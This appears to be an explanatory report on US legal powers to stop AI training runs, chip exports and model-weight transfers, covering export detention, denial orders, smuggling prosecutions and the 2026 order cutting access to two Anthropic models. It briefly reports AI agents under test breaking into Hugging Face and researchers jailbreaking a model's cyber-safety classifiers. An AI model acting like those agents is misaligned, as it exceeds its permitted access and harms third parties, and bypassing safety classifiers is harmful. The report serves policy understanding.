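# Government power to halt AI training runs, chip shipments and transfers of model weights during an investigation

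## What does it mean to hold a training run, a chip shipment or a transfer of model weights?

A hold is a temporary order or act that stops an activity while officials investigate, before any finding of fault. Governments use holds in many fields. For example, customs officers keep a suspect crate in a warehouse, and aviation regulators ground an aircraft type after a crash while they look for the cause. An official who suspects illegal or dangerous use of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) may want to stop the training run that produces a model, a shipment of the chips that training requires, or a transfer of the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work.

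US export law allows officials to detain goods leaving the country, but there is much less law on stopping AI systems in operation. The legal scholar Oren Perez, in *The Law of Stop* (2026), surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping. He found no American instrument written for AI that confers a power to halt a running system. Officials who want to stop one have to use a power from another field of law or ask the operator to stop it.

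### A hold, a ban, a license, a penalty and a pause

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 contains most of the measures that people confuse with a hold. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would permanently prohibit the development of artificial superintelligence. Unlike a hold, this ban has no end date and doesn't require suspicion of anyone in particular. The bill would also create a license requirement, under which companies would need government authorization before developing or distributing certain advanced models. People who recklessly break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, but that penalty would follow a finding of fault, whereas a hold comes before one. The bill, which is still in committee, would also temporarily halt some advanced development, but for a whole class of models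 rather than one activity under investigation. The proposed power to order a potentially dangerous system off the internet is the closest to a hold, provided the order lapses or comes up for review.

In practice, a license requirement can differ little from a hold. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can send a company a private "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without a published rule. The company must then stop shipping until it receives a license, even though officials have not accused it of anything or promised a date for an answer.

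Detention also differs from seizure. Detention is a hold in the strict sense, because it keeps goods from moving while officials check them and does not change who owns them. Seizure takes goods into government custody, usually as a step towards forfeiture. Officers who seize property need probable cause to believe that it is subject to forfeiture, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's enforcement regulation specifies no level of proof for detaining an item that is about to leave the country.

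A voluntary pause can look like a hold from outside, but the company decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume, whereas under a hold an official or a court decides. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), restarted a larger run only on August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. When OpenAI decided in August to delay the release of its Astra model, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

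### Suspicion of a violation and suspicion of danger

Many powers to halt an activity require officials to suspect a violation, for example that a crate of chips with papers for one country is really going to another, for which the exporter has no license. Officials can't use these powers to stop a training run because they believe it will produce a dangerous model, such as one able to break into well-defended computer networks, if no law forbids the run.

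The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), lets the Secretary of Commerce detain or seize controlled items "in any form", as well as vehicles and vessels believed to carry items exported in violation of the rules. The Secretary holds these powers to enforce the export rules, so there is nothing to enforce if no rule or order restricts the export, even when the buyer's plans are worrying.

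Legislatures have created powers based on danger in other fields, and Perez describes several. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second crash, on preliminary evidence and before any finding of cause. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order, effective for up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. The law may still require a judge even where danger is enough to justify action. For example, a federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must petition a district court.

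For AI, the nearest American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that it was still in committee. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, whether or not anyone had broken the law, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying the order. It covers only systems that an operator offers to others, so it would not reach a model still in training. It also excludes incidents during structured testing.

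The gap matters more for training than for chips. When a shipment needs a license, officials who are worried about the buyer can refuse to grant one, and any attempt to ship without it is a violation. Training a model inside the United States requires no license that officials could refuse. Perez notes that the main executive order on frontier AI, from June 2026, expressly declines to authorize mandatory licensing of model development.

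### What a training run is, and how it stops

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Training uses specialized chips, often called GPUs or AI accelerators, that do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. They run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, adjust the weights slightly and repeat, for weeks or months. A later stage, reinforcement learning, has the model attempt tasks and adjusts the weights according to its scores. The pauses of summer 2026 mostly concerned this stage. OpenAI's largest run so far, for GPT-6 Astra, used more than 100,000 GPUs, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

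The developer's engineers start and stop a training run, but another company may own the machines. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing Through the Cloud* that some AI companies manage their own data centers while others rent capacity from cloud providers. A provider can restrict a customer's access to chips, so it can stop a run without the developer's help. Billing records and basic data on hardware use would probably let the provider recognize a large training run and estimate how much computing it has used. But the provider cannot check the training data or the testing of the model without access to the customer's code and data. If officials address a hold only to the provider, the provider can cut off a suspect customer but is poorly placed to judge which of that customer's runs is dangerous.

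Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) lists three measures: throttling, suspending and shutting down. Throttling a training run means giving it fewer chips or less time on them. Suspending it means halting the computation at a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and the other records the training program needs to resume. Developers already save checkpoints regularly because some of the many chips will fail, so even an abrupt stop usually loses only the work since the last save. Shutting down ends the run, but the saved files remain unless somebody deletes them.

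Companies have paused training runs, so a pause is technically possible. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers a second stop at OpenAI, in September 2026, after which the company resumed reinforcement learning on October 1. Pausing is expensive because chips sit idle and time is lost. The checkpoint also creates a legal problem. It contains a complete set of weights, so a suspended run leaves behind a model that is unfinished but may already be usable. An order that halts the chips but does not cover the checkpoint would not prevent the developer from running that model, sending it abroad or continuing the training in another data center.

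### Chips in a crate, weights in a file

A chip shipment passes from the manufacturer or seller to a freight forwarder, which arranges the transport, then to a carrier, through customs and on to the buyer. Each has physical control for a while, and an order to any of them can stop the goods. Bureau of Industry and Security officers may detain items at ports, in warehouses, on a forwarder's premises or where they are manufactured, and may prevent them from being loaded. The effect of a hold is mostly reversible, because the buyer receives the same chips late once they are released.

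Chips are much harder to hold after delivery. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded the technical readiness of ways to control AI hardware. It found no technological hurdle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, or to imposing restrictions at data centers. It gave its lowest grade, for methods without a functional prototype, to hardware features that would verify a chip's location or limit its use remotely. These were preliminary estimates from July 2025, but they explain why officials prefer to stop chips before they leave the warehouse.

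Weights are even harder to hold, because the developer, any cloud provider that stores the files and everyone who has obtained a copy all have them. A transfer creates another copy and leaves the original in place. To stop it, the developer or provider has to block the connection, close the account or withdraw the credentials before the copy is complete. After that, an order can forbid a recipient within reach of the law to use or pass on the file, but it cannot undo the transfer. Perez observes that a deletion order against one party may leave copies with others, and that outsiders can hardly confirm that anyone has deleted a model. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum in 2021 to delete models that it had developed from its users' biometric data, the agency relied on the company's own sworn statement as evidence of compliance. Barnett and colleagues expect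 it to be very hard to prevent the use of weights that reach malicious actors or the public.

With remote access, the customer sends requests over a network and receives answers, but the weights stay where they are. The developer can end this access at any moment, as Anthropic did for two of its models in June 2026 after a US government order about foreign users.

### How much time a hold has

The difference in speed is easy to work out. Take a model with one trillion parameters and store each in two bytes. The file is then 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second needs

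16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds,

or about 27 minutes. This assumes that the transfer has the whole link to itself. At one gigabit per second it would take about four and a half hours, and at 100 gigabits less than three minutes. Storing the numbers more coarsely, at half a byte each, cuts every figure to a quarter. A developer can also cap outgoing traffic on purpose and stretch the time a great deal. Without such a cap the answer is minutes or hours, against days for a shipment of chips and months for a large training run.

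Few institutions can react in 27 minutes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own models during training and testing. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring finding something of concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is quick by official standards, as the AI Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report an incident, but the file in the example could be transferred twice in those 60 minutes.

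A hold on weights must therefore be in force before the transfer begins. It can be a standing rule against sending the file without permission, or an order to a particular company not to send it during an inquiry. In both cases, the company's own technical controls block the transfer. With chips, officials can still act on a tip while the goods are in transit. A training run gives them the most time, but a hold becomes less valuable as the run proceeds because each checkpoint is likely to be more capable than the last.

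A transfer of model weights can also be a physical shipment. Two terabytes of weights fit on a portable drive, which a courier can carry onto an aircraft. The weights then travel only as fast as the courier, and customs officers can detain the drive like any other object.

### Where the power to stop comes from

An official's power can come from a specific statute with its own purpose, trigger, procedure and limits, such as the Federal Aviation Administration's grounding power or the detention power in ECRA. It can also come from a general emergency statute, such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President control transactions with a foreign interest after declaring a national emergency. Officials without a power of their own can ask a court for an order, as the Secretary of Labor must in the workplace example. If none of these is available, they can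 make a request. According to Perez, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request, complying under protest, and the delay rested on voluntary agreements. The sources can overlap. The Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, lists both ECRA and IEEPA among the authorities for its enforcement work. The source officials rely on determines whether a company may refuse, what the government has to show and who can lift the hold.

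Whatever the source of the power, it has to reach whoever controls the object, and in time.

| Object | Who holds it | How a hold stops it | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | The developer, and the cloud provider or other owner of the data center | The developer halts the run at a checkpoint, or the provider cuts off the chips | When the run is complete, or earlier if a usable checkpoint has left the developer's control |
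| Chip shipment | The seller, freight forwarder, carrier or customs, in turn | Officials keep the crate in a warehouse or prevent its loading | When the buyer abroad has the chips |
| Transfer of model weights | The developer, any cloud provider that stores the file, and anyone with a copy | The developer or provider blocks the transfer before a full copy exists elsewhere | When the copy is complete, about 27 minutes after the start in the example |

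## Can US officials stop a chip shipment on suspicion?

US officials can stop a shipment of AI chips on suspicion while it is still in the country. They need very little evidence to hold the chips for inspection, but more to seize them. Once the chips are abroad, officials depend largely on other governments and the seller.

In a recent smuggling case, federal prosecutors in California allege that trader Greg Lui shipped $300 million worth of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore. According to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*, one of his orders was for 27 servers containing Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $7.6 million. Suppose a similar shipment is on its way to an airport with papers for a data center in Singapore, and BIS receives a tip that the real buyer is in China.

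### Filing and inspection

Before a shipment leaves, the exporter or its freight forwarder must file Electronic Export Information with the government, describing the goods and giving their value, the recipient and any license. The deadline is two hours before departure for air cargo and 24 hours before loading for a ship, so officials who learn of a shipment only from the filing have little time to act. BIS can investigate false filings. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, both part of the Department of Homeland Security, can also enforce the filing rules. Lying about the recipient is therefore itself a violation, even when the stated destination requires no license.

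What else officials have to prove depends on whether the shipment needs a license. Companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centers without one for more than two years, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. The main exception was that buyers needed a license if their headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS introduced that requirement in November 2023 and restated it in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. If the shipment's papers named an independent Singaporean firm, officials had to find evidence of a Chinese buyer behind it.

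A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 changed this. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list and notes exceptions for certain US-related buyers and preapproved entities. Unless an exception applies, shipping the 27 servers to Singapore without a license is illegal whoever the buyer is, so officials no longer need to find out who the real buyer is before they can call the export illegal.

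In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to ship Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China. HeadTopics reports that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. A shipment of H200s to Shanghai may therefore be legal, and an inspector has to check the quantity and recipient against the license.

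Officers from the Bureau of Industry and Security's Office of Export Enforcement may open the crate, identify and count the servers, and check their value against the filing. They may also question the exporter and the carrier and demand invoices, letters of credit and correspondence. They can generally search without a warrant at the border. The bureau's regulation leaves the constitutional limits on searches in place, so they may need a warrant or the owner's consent to search a warehouse far inland, unless there is an emergency.

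### Detention

If the shipping documents leave doubts, officers can detain the shipment. The regulation sets no standard of proof for detention, so an anonymous tip or an oddity in the filing is enough. Officers can also detain goods that turn out not to need a license, because the purpose of detention is to find out whether they need one.

Neither ECRA nor the regulation limits how long a detention may last. For imports, section 1499 of title 19 of the U.S. Code gives customs officers five working days to decide whether to release or detain goods they examine. If they reach no final decision within 30 days, the law treats the goods as refused entry, and the importer can protest. The export rules contain no equivalent. They also do not require written notice of a detention, although officers who take a sample must tell the exporter and the recipient by letter.

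The owner's best course is usually to answer the officers' questions. For the 27 servers, the exporter could produce the Singaporean company's ownership records, its lease on a data center and evidence that the building has enough power. If the answers are convincing, the officers release the goods. Because a determined smuggler can forge all of these documents, an honest exporter with a new customer may wait a long time while officials check them abroad.

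US officials can order a carrier to return or unload a shipment even after the servers are on an aircraft, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 758.8 Return or unloading of cargo at direction of BIS*. An earlier wording of the section required officials to have "reasonable grounds to believe" that a violation had occurred or would occur, and it let them send the order to any connecting carrier, including one in a foreign country. An airline that wants to keep flying to the United States has good reason to comply, but it can return only the cargo it still has on board.

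### Seizure and forfeiture

Officers must seize the servers to keep them, which requires probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis in fact but well short of the proof needed for a conviction. A forged end-user statement together with messages about a delivery to Shenzhen would probably be enough, but a tip alone would not.

Two statutes support the seizure, ECRA's enforcement section and a 1917 law prompted by concern about wartime arms shipments. Under the 1917 law, the U.S. Code's *§ 401. Illegal exportation of war materials*, officers may seize arms "or other articles" if they have probable cause to believe that someone intends to export them illegally. In 1997, Congress added a separate power for the Secretary of Commerce that covers any commodity or technology other than arms. The same section lets officials seize the aircraft, ship or truck carrying the goods, which gives transport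 companies a strong reason to cooperate.

The government becomes the owner only through forfeiture, which can be administrative or judicial. In an administrative forfeiture, the agency notifies the owner and takes title if nobody files a claim. Under the customs statutes, this is generally available only for merchandise worth up to $500,000. The 27 servers in the example cost $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each, so a shipment of two exceeds the limit. The government will have to bring a case in federal court for most shipments of AI servers.

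The owner can contest the forfeiture there, or can petition the agency for remission or mitigation, which means returning some or all of the property as a matter of leniency. General forfeiture law sets deadlines for administrative cases. The agency must normally send notice within 60 days of the seizure, and once an owner has filed a claim, the government has 90 days to go to court or return the property. But Congress exempted seizures under the 1917 statute and the customs title from these deadlines, and large consignments don't qualify for the administrative route anyway. The owner of a few million dollars' worth of servers therefore can't count on a decision by a fixed date. Even if the servers are returned, the loss can be severe, because newer chips will have reduced their value.

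### Temporary denial orders

A detention stops one shipment. If the same trader has more servers in other warehouses, officials would have to find and detain each shipment. A temporary denial order is broader, because it suspends the trader's right to take part in exports from the United States.

Under the eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, BIS applies for an order to the Assistant Secretary of Commerce, a senior official in the same department, and the trader has no right to a hearing beforehand. BIS must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an "imminent violation". A violation may be imminent "either in time or in degree of likelihood", so BIS doesn't have to know when the next shipment will leave. It can instead point to past conduct that was significant, deliberate, covert or likely to recur, such as inventing a set of customers. A clerical error in one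 filing would not normally be enough.

An order lasts for up to 180 days. BIS must request any renewal at least 20 days before the order expires. The Assistant Secretary can then extend it by another 180 days, or by up to a year if the apparent violations form a continuing pattern, and can renew it any number of times. The trader can oppose a renewal in writing up to seven days before the order expires and can insist on a hearing, but the only issue is whether the order is still necessary to prevent an imminent violation.

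The trader can also appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The judge has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary of Commerce then has five more to decide. Under these deadlines an appeal should take about three weeks, but one recent case took longer. Belgian businessman Hans De Geetere and his company appealed in February 2026 against an order that BIS had issued in August 2022. The judge recommended in May that the Under Secretary dismiss the appeal as moot (Federal Register, 2026).

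Unlike a detention, a temporary denial order is public. Manufacturers, forwarders and banks can see the trader's name and stop dealing with it, and BIS can extend the order to related persons to keep the business from continuing under another name. That seems well suited to chip smuggling, where the same people use a series of front companies. But publication warns everyone involved that an investigation is under way, which may explain why prosecutors prefer arrests. The Justice Department's announcements of its two best-known AI chip cases describe arrests and criminal charges, and in one case seizures, but don't mention a temporary denial order.

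### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also stop shipments that break no existing rule. Many export controls depend on what the exporter knows. For example, a company may need no license to sell an ordinary item abroad unless it knows that the buyer will use it to build missiles. BIS can supply that knowledge by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it warns the company that a certain kind of export carries such a risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes the EAR's controls on particular uses and users, which include this power.

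Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they impose a new duty on companies, but ECRA exempts export controls from that procedure. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the letters as a way to avoid the delay of rulemaking. A letter binds only the company that receives it, but in a market with very few suppliers that can be almost as effective as a general rule. The letters are private, and the public usually learns about them from the recipients.

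Nvidia received an is-informed letter in August 2022 that required it, effective immediately, to get a license to export its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. Nvidia told investors that the government had cited the risk of military use. BIS published general rules about six weeks later, on October 7. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) saw the letters as a way for the agency to act on new technologies before its slower regulations were ready.

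In October 2024 analysts took apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC could not lawfully supply Huawei without a US license. TSMC informed the Commerce Department, which in November ordered the company by letter to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips of the kind used for AI. The department could do this although TSMC is a foreign company, because US export rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

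In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip in China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the published limits. The company expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments as a result. The government said the requirement would last indefinitely, but it began granting licenses in August.

Only the TSMC letter followed a suspected violation, and in that case BIS restricted a whole category of exports to China, not just sales to the customer suspected of passing the chip to Huawei. The two Nvidia letters were changes of policy, and nobody had accused Nvidia of breaking the rules. The order Anthropic received in June 2026 about foreign users of its models was probably a letter of the same kind.

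BIS could write to the manufacturer of the 27 servers and require a license for any further sale to the suspect trader. That would stop the next order before it ships, but officers would still have to find and detain any servers the manufacturer has already handed over.

| Power | What officials need | What it stops | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | No stated level of suspicion | One consignment | No stated limit |
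| Seizure | Probable cause | One consignment, and possibly the vehicle carrying it | Until the government returns the goods or obtains their forfeiture |
| Temporary denial order | An imminent violation, in time or likelihood | The trader's dealings in US exports | Up to 180 days, renewable |
| "Is informed" letter | A risk of forbidden use or diversion | Unlicensed exports of the listed items by the recipient | Until BIS withdraws or replaces it |

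The November 2026 rule creates another use for these letters. It requires a license for chips destined for any data center worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to National Law Review, BIS may also impose the requirement by informing a party that particular items present an unacceptable risk of ending up in such a data center. Officials who distrust a data center operator can now require its suppliers to get a license without first proving who its customers are.

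### What officials intercepted in recent smuggling cases

Prosecutors have brought several large cases since 2025, but the seizures they have announced are small compared with the trade they describe. The clearest success is Operation Gatekeeper, which the Department of Justice announced in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the wider investigation, but it didn't publish the amount of each, so these figures don't show what share of Hsu's chips officials caught.

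The same investigation shows how smugglers try to get past an inspection. According to the charges against another defendant, Fanyue Gong, workers at US warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with the name of an invented company, Sandkyan. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Officials still detained some equipment. Prosecutors allege that a third man, Benlin Yuan, then led discussions about a story his company could tell to get it released, including false information about the final customer. Gong and Yuan had not been convicted when the department announced the case. If the allegation is true, the detention worked as intended, and the pressure to explain the goods produced more evidence.

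The second case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people associated with Supermicro, a California server manufacturer: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a broker. Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) stresses that the company is not a defendant. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The manufacturer shipped many of them from the United States to its own premises in Taiwan and then to the buyer, whose shipping company repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April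 and mid-May 2025 alone, about ten times the value of everything seized in Operation Gatekeeper, and the department does not report intercepting any of the shipments.

Supermicro's compliance staff had become suspicious earlier, and they held shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly had the holds lifted and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and the real machines were already in China. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers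 onto the replicas.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026, according to EconoTimes. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang remains at large, and the allegations against both are unproven. But the case already raises doubts about relying on companies to police their own exports. A company can stop a shipment faster than any official can, and its staff know the customer better. But a compliance officer has little chance of stopping a shipment if the people who want to send it are senior enough to overrule the hold.

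In the Lui case, officials arrested the trader in October 2026 for shipments that had left in 2023 and 2024. The paperwork seemed valid, according to EconoTimes, because the servers could go to Malaysia and Singapore without a license at the time. An airport inspector could have opened every crate and found what the papers described, so stopping the servers would have required information about what was going to happen in Singapore. The new license requirement makes such shipments easier to stop, though it will also delay many legitimate ones.

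### Once the chips are abroad

Under BIS's regulation, officers may inspect, detain and seize goods "inside or outside of the United States". That authority comes from American law and doesn't allow them to force open a warehouse in Johor or Bangkok. When BIS rewrote its enforcement rules, it noted in the Federal Register (2020) that ECRA permits investigations abroad "consistent with applicable law". In practice, officers need the host government's consent and usually the help of its police.

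Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore's government could facilitate American checks on companies there, but Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Its police can act when someone breaks Singaporean law, for example by making a false declaration to a supplier. Wong also said that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. Singaporean customs officers cannot detain chips that never enter the country, such as those shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia.

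The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean data center company, shows how long this cooperation can take to produce a formal stop. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring picked up possible diversion of chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, which served as the effective hold. American officers and Singaporean police inspected the company's site the same month, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. BIS added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist only in November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. When the US authorities announced their criminal investigation, they had not charged Megaspeed or its chief executive.

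Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data center operators in the country should comply with the new American rule. Malaysia has also required permits since July 2025 for exports and transshipments of American AI chips, which gives its customs officers their own legal ground to stop them. In Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They believed 74 of the servers had entered China. These efforts help, but each government decides which cases to pursue, and an American official with an urgent tip cannot order any of them to act.

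BIS has few people for this work. For years a single export control officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia, a region through which billions of dollars' worth of AI servers pass. The Justice and Commerce Departments said in 2026 that they had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. American officials believe that more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips have reached China illegally, according to Bloomberg's sources as cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. That estimate comes from anonymous sources and is hard to check, but even if it is several times too high, officials are intercepting only a small part of the trade. This is mainly because they lack timely information about buyers, not because they lack legal authority at the American border.

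The November rule gives US officials some authority over chips that are already installed. A foreign data center operator needs a license to start using covered chips to provide Chinese companies with more than the permitted computing power. BIS can punish an operator that ignores this requirement or cut off its future supplies, but it cannot detain the chips unless local authorities cooperate.

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more information about where chips end up. As introduced, it would require exporters to fit advanced chips with a way to verify their location, and to tell BIS promptly if they learn that chips have gone to the wrong place or the wrong user. BIS would then hear about a diversion in days rather than months. The bill would not give BIS a new way to stop the chips, and an alert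 from a data center in China would come too late for officials to detain the shipment.

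## What happened when the US cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the same kind of letter it had used to stop chip sales to China. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that same evening, and the public one stayed off for about 18 days. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), this was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

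### From release to recall

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. A jailbreak, or way around the safeguards, could therefore give an ordinary customer some of the abilities Anthropic had reserved for the trusted group.

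Anthropic had told officials several times about the release of Fable and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). People close to the matter said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story, that agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested Fable and approved it days before the launch. No law required that approval, and the executive order on frontier AI that the President had signed a week earlier gave officials no means of stopping a release.

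Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was also testing Fable that week. Its researchers found prompts that got past the model's safeguards and made it give out information about software vulnerabilities, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

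Officials first spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to a source at the company, the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without providing details. Anthropic left them up. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm, and both models were offline by about 10 pm.

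Some accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), describe the 90 minutes as Anthropic's deadline for complying with the letter. In the Axios chronology, the deadline came with the earlier phone call and expired at 2:30 pm, nearly three hours before the letter arrived. The difference matters because the call, however threatening, was a request that Anthropic could lawfully refuse. The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic risked prosecution for ignoring it.

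### What the letter required

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. But reporters at Bloomberg and Reuters saw copies of the letter, so its main terms are public.

*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, quotes the letter's central passage. "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a license to export or transfer the models to any destination or to any foreign person, "wherever located". This included deemed exports, which are releases to foreign nationals inside the United States, so the rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. The requirement would last until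 BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

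An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using the second, a provision about particular countries, to require a license for every foreigner in the world. It is also doubtful whether using a model over a network counts as an export.

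Accounts differ on whether Lutnick ordered a suspension or imposed a license requirement. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a directive "to suspend all access" by foreign nationals, and Reuters also reported a suspension, but the passage Bloomberg quoted imposes a license requirement. Either would have had the same effect on the evening of June 12, because Anthropic had no license. If the department read the law correctly, any foreign national's use of Fable after 5:21 pm was a violation until officials approved a license application.

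Anthropic also said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An internet address may reveal a customer's location, but the letter covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris. Anthropic therefore cut off its American customers too, although the letter did not restrict them. Its other models stayed online.

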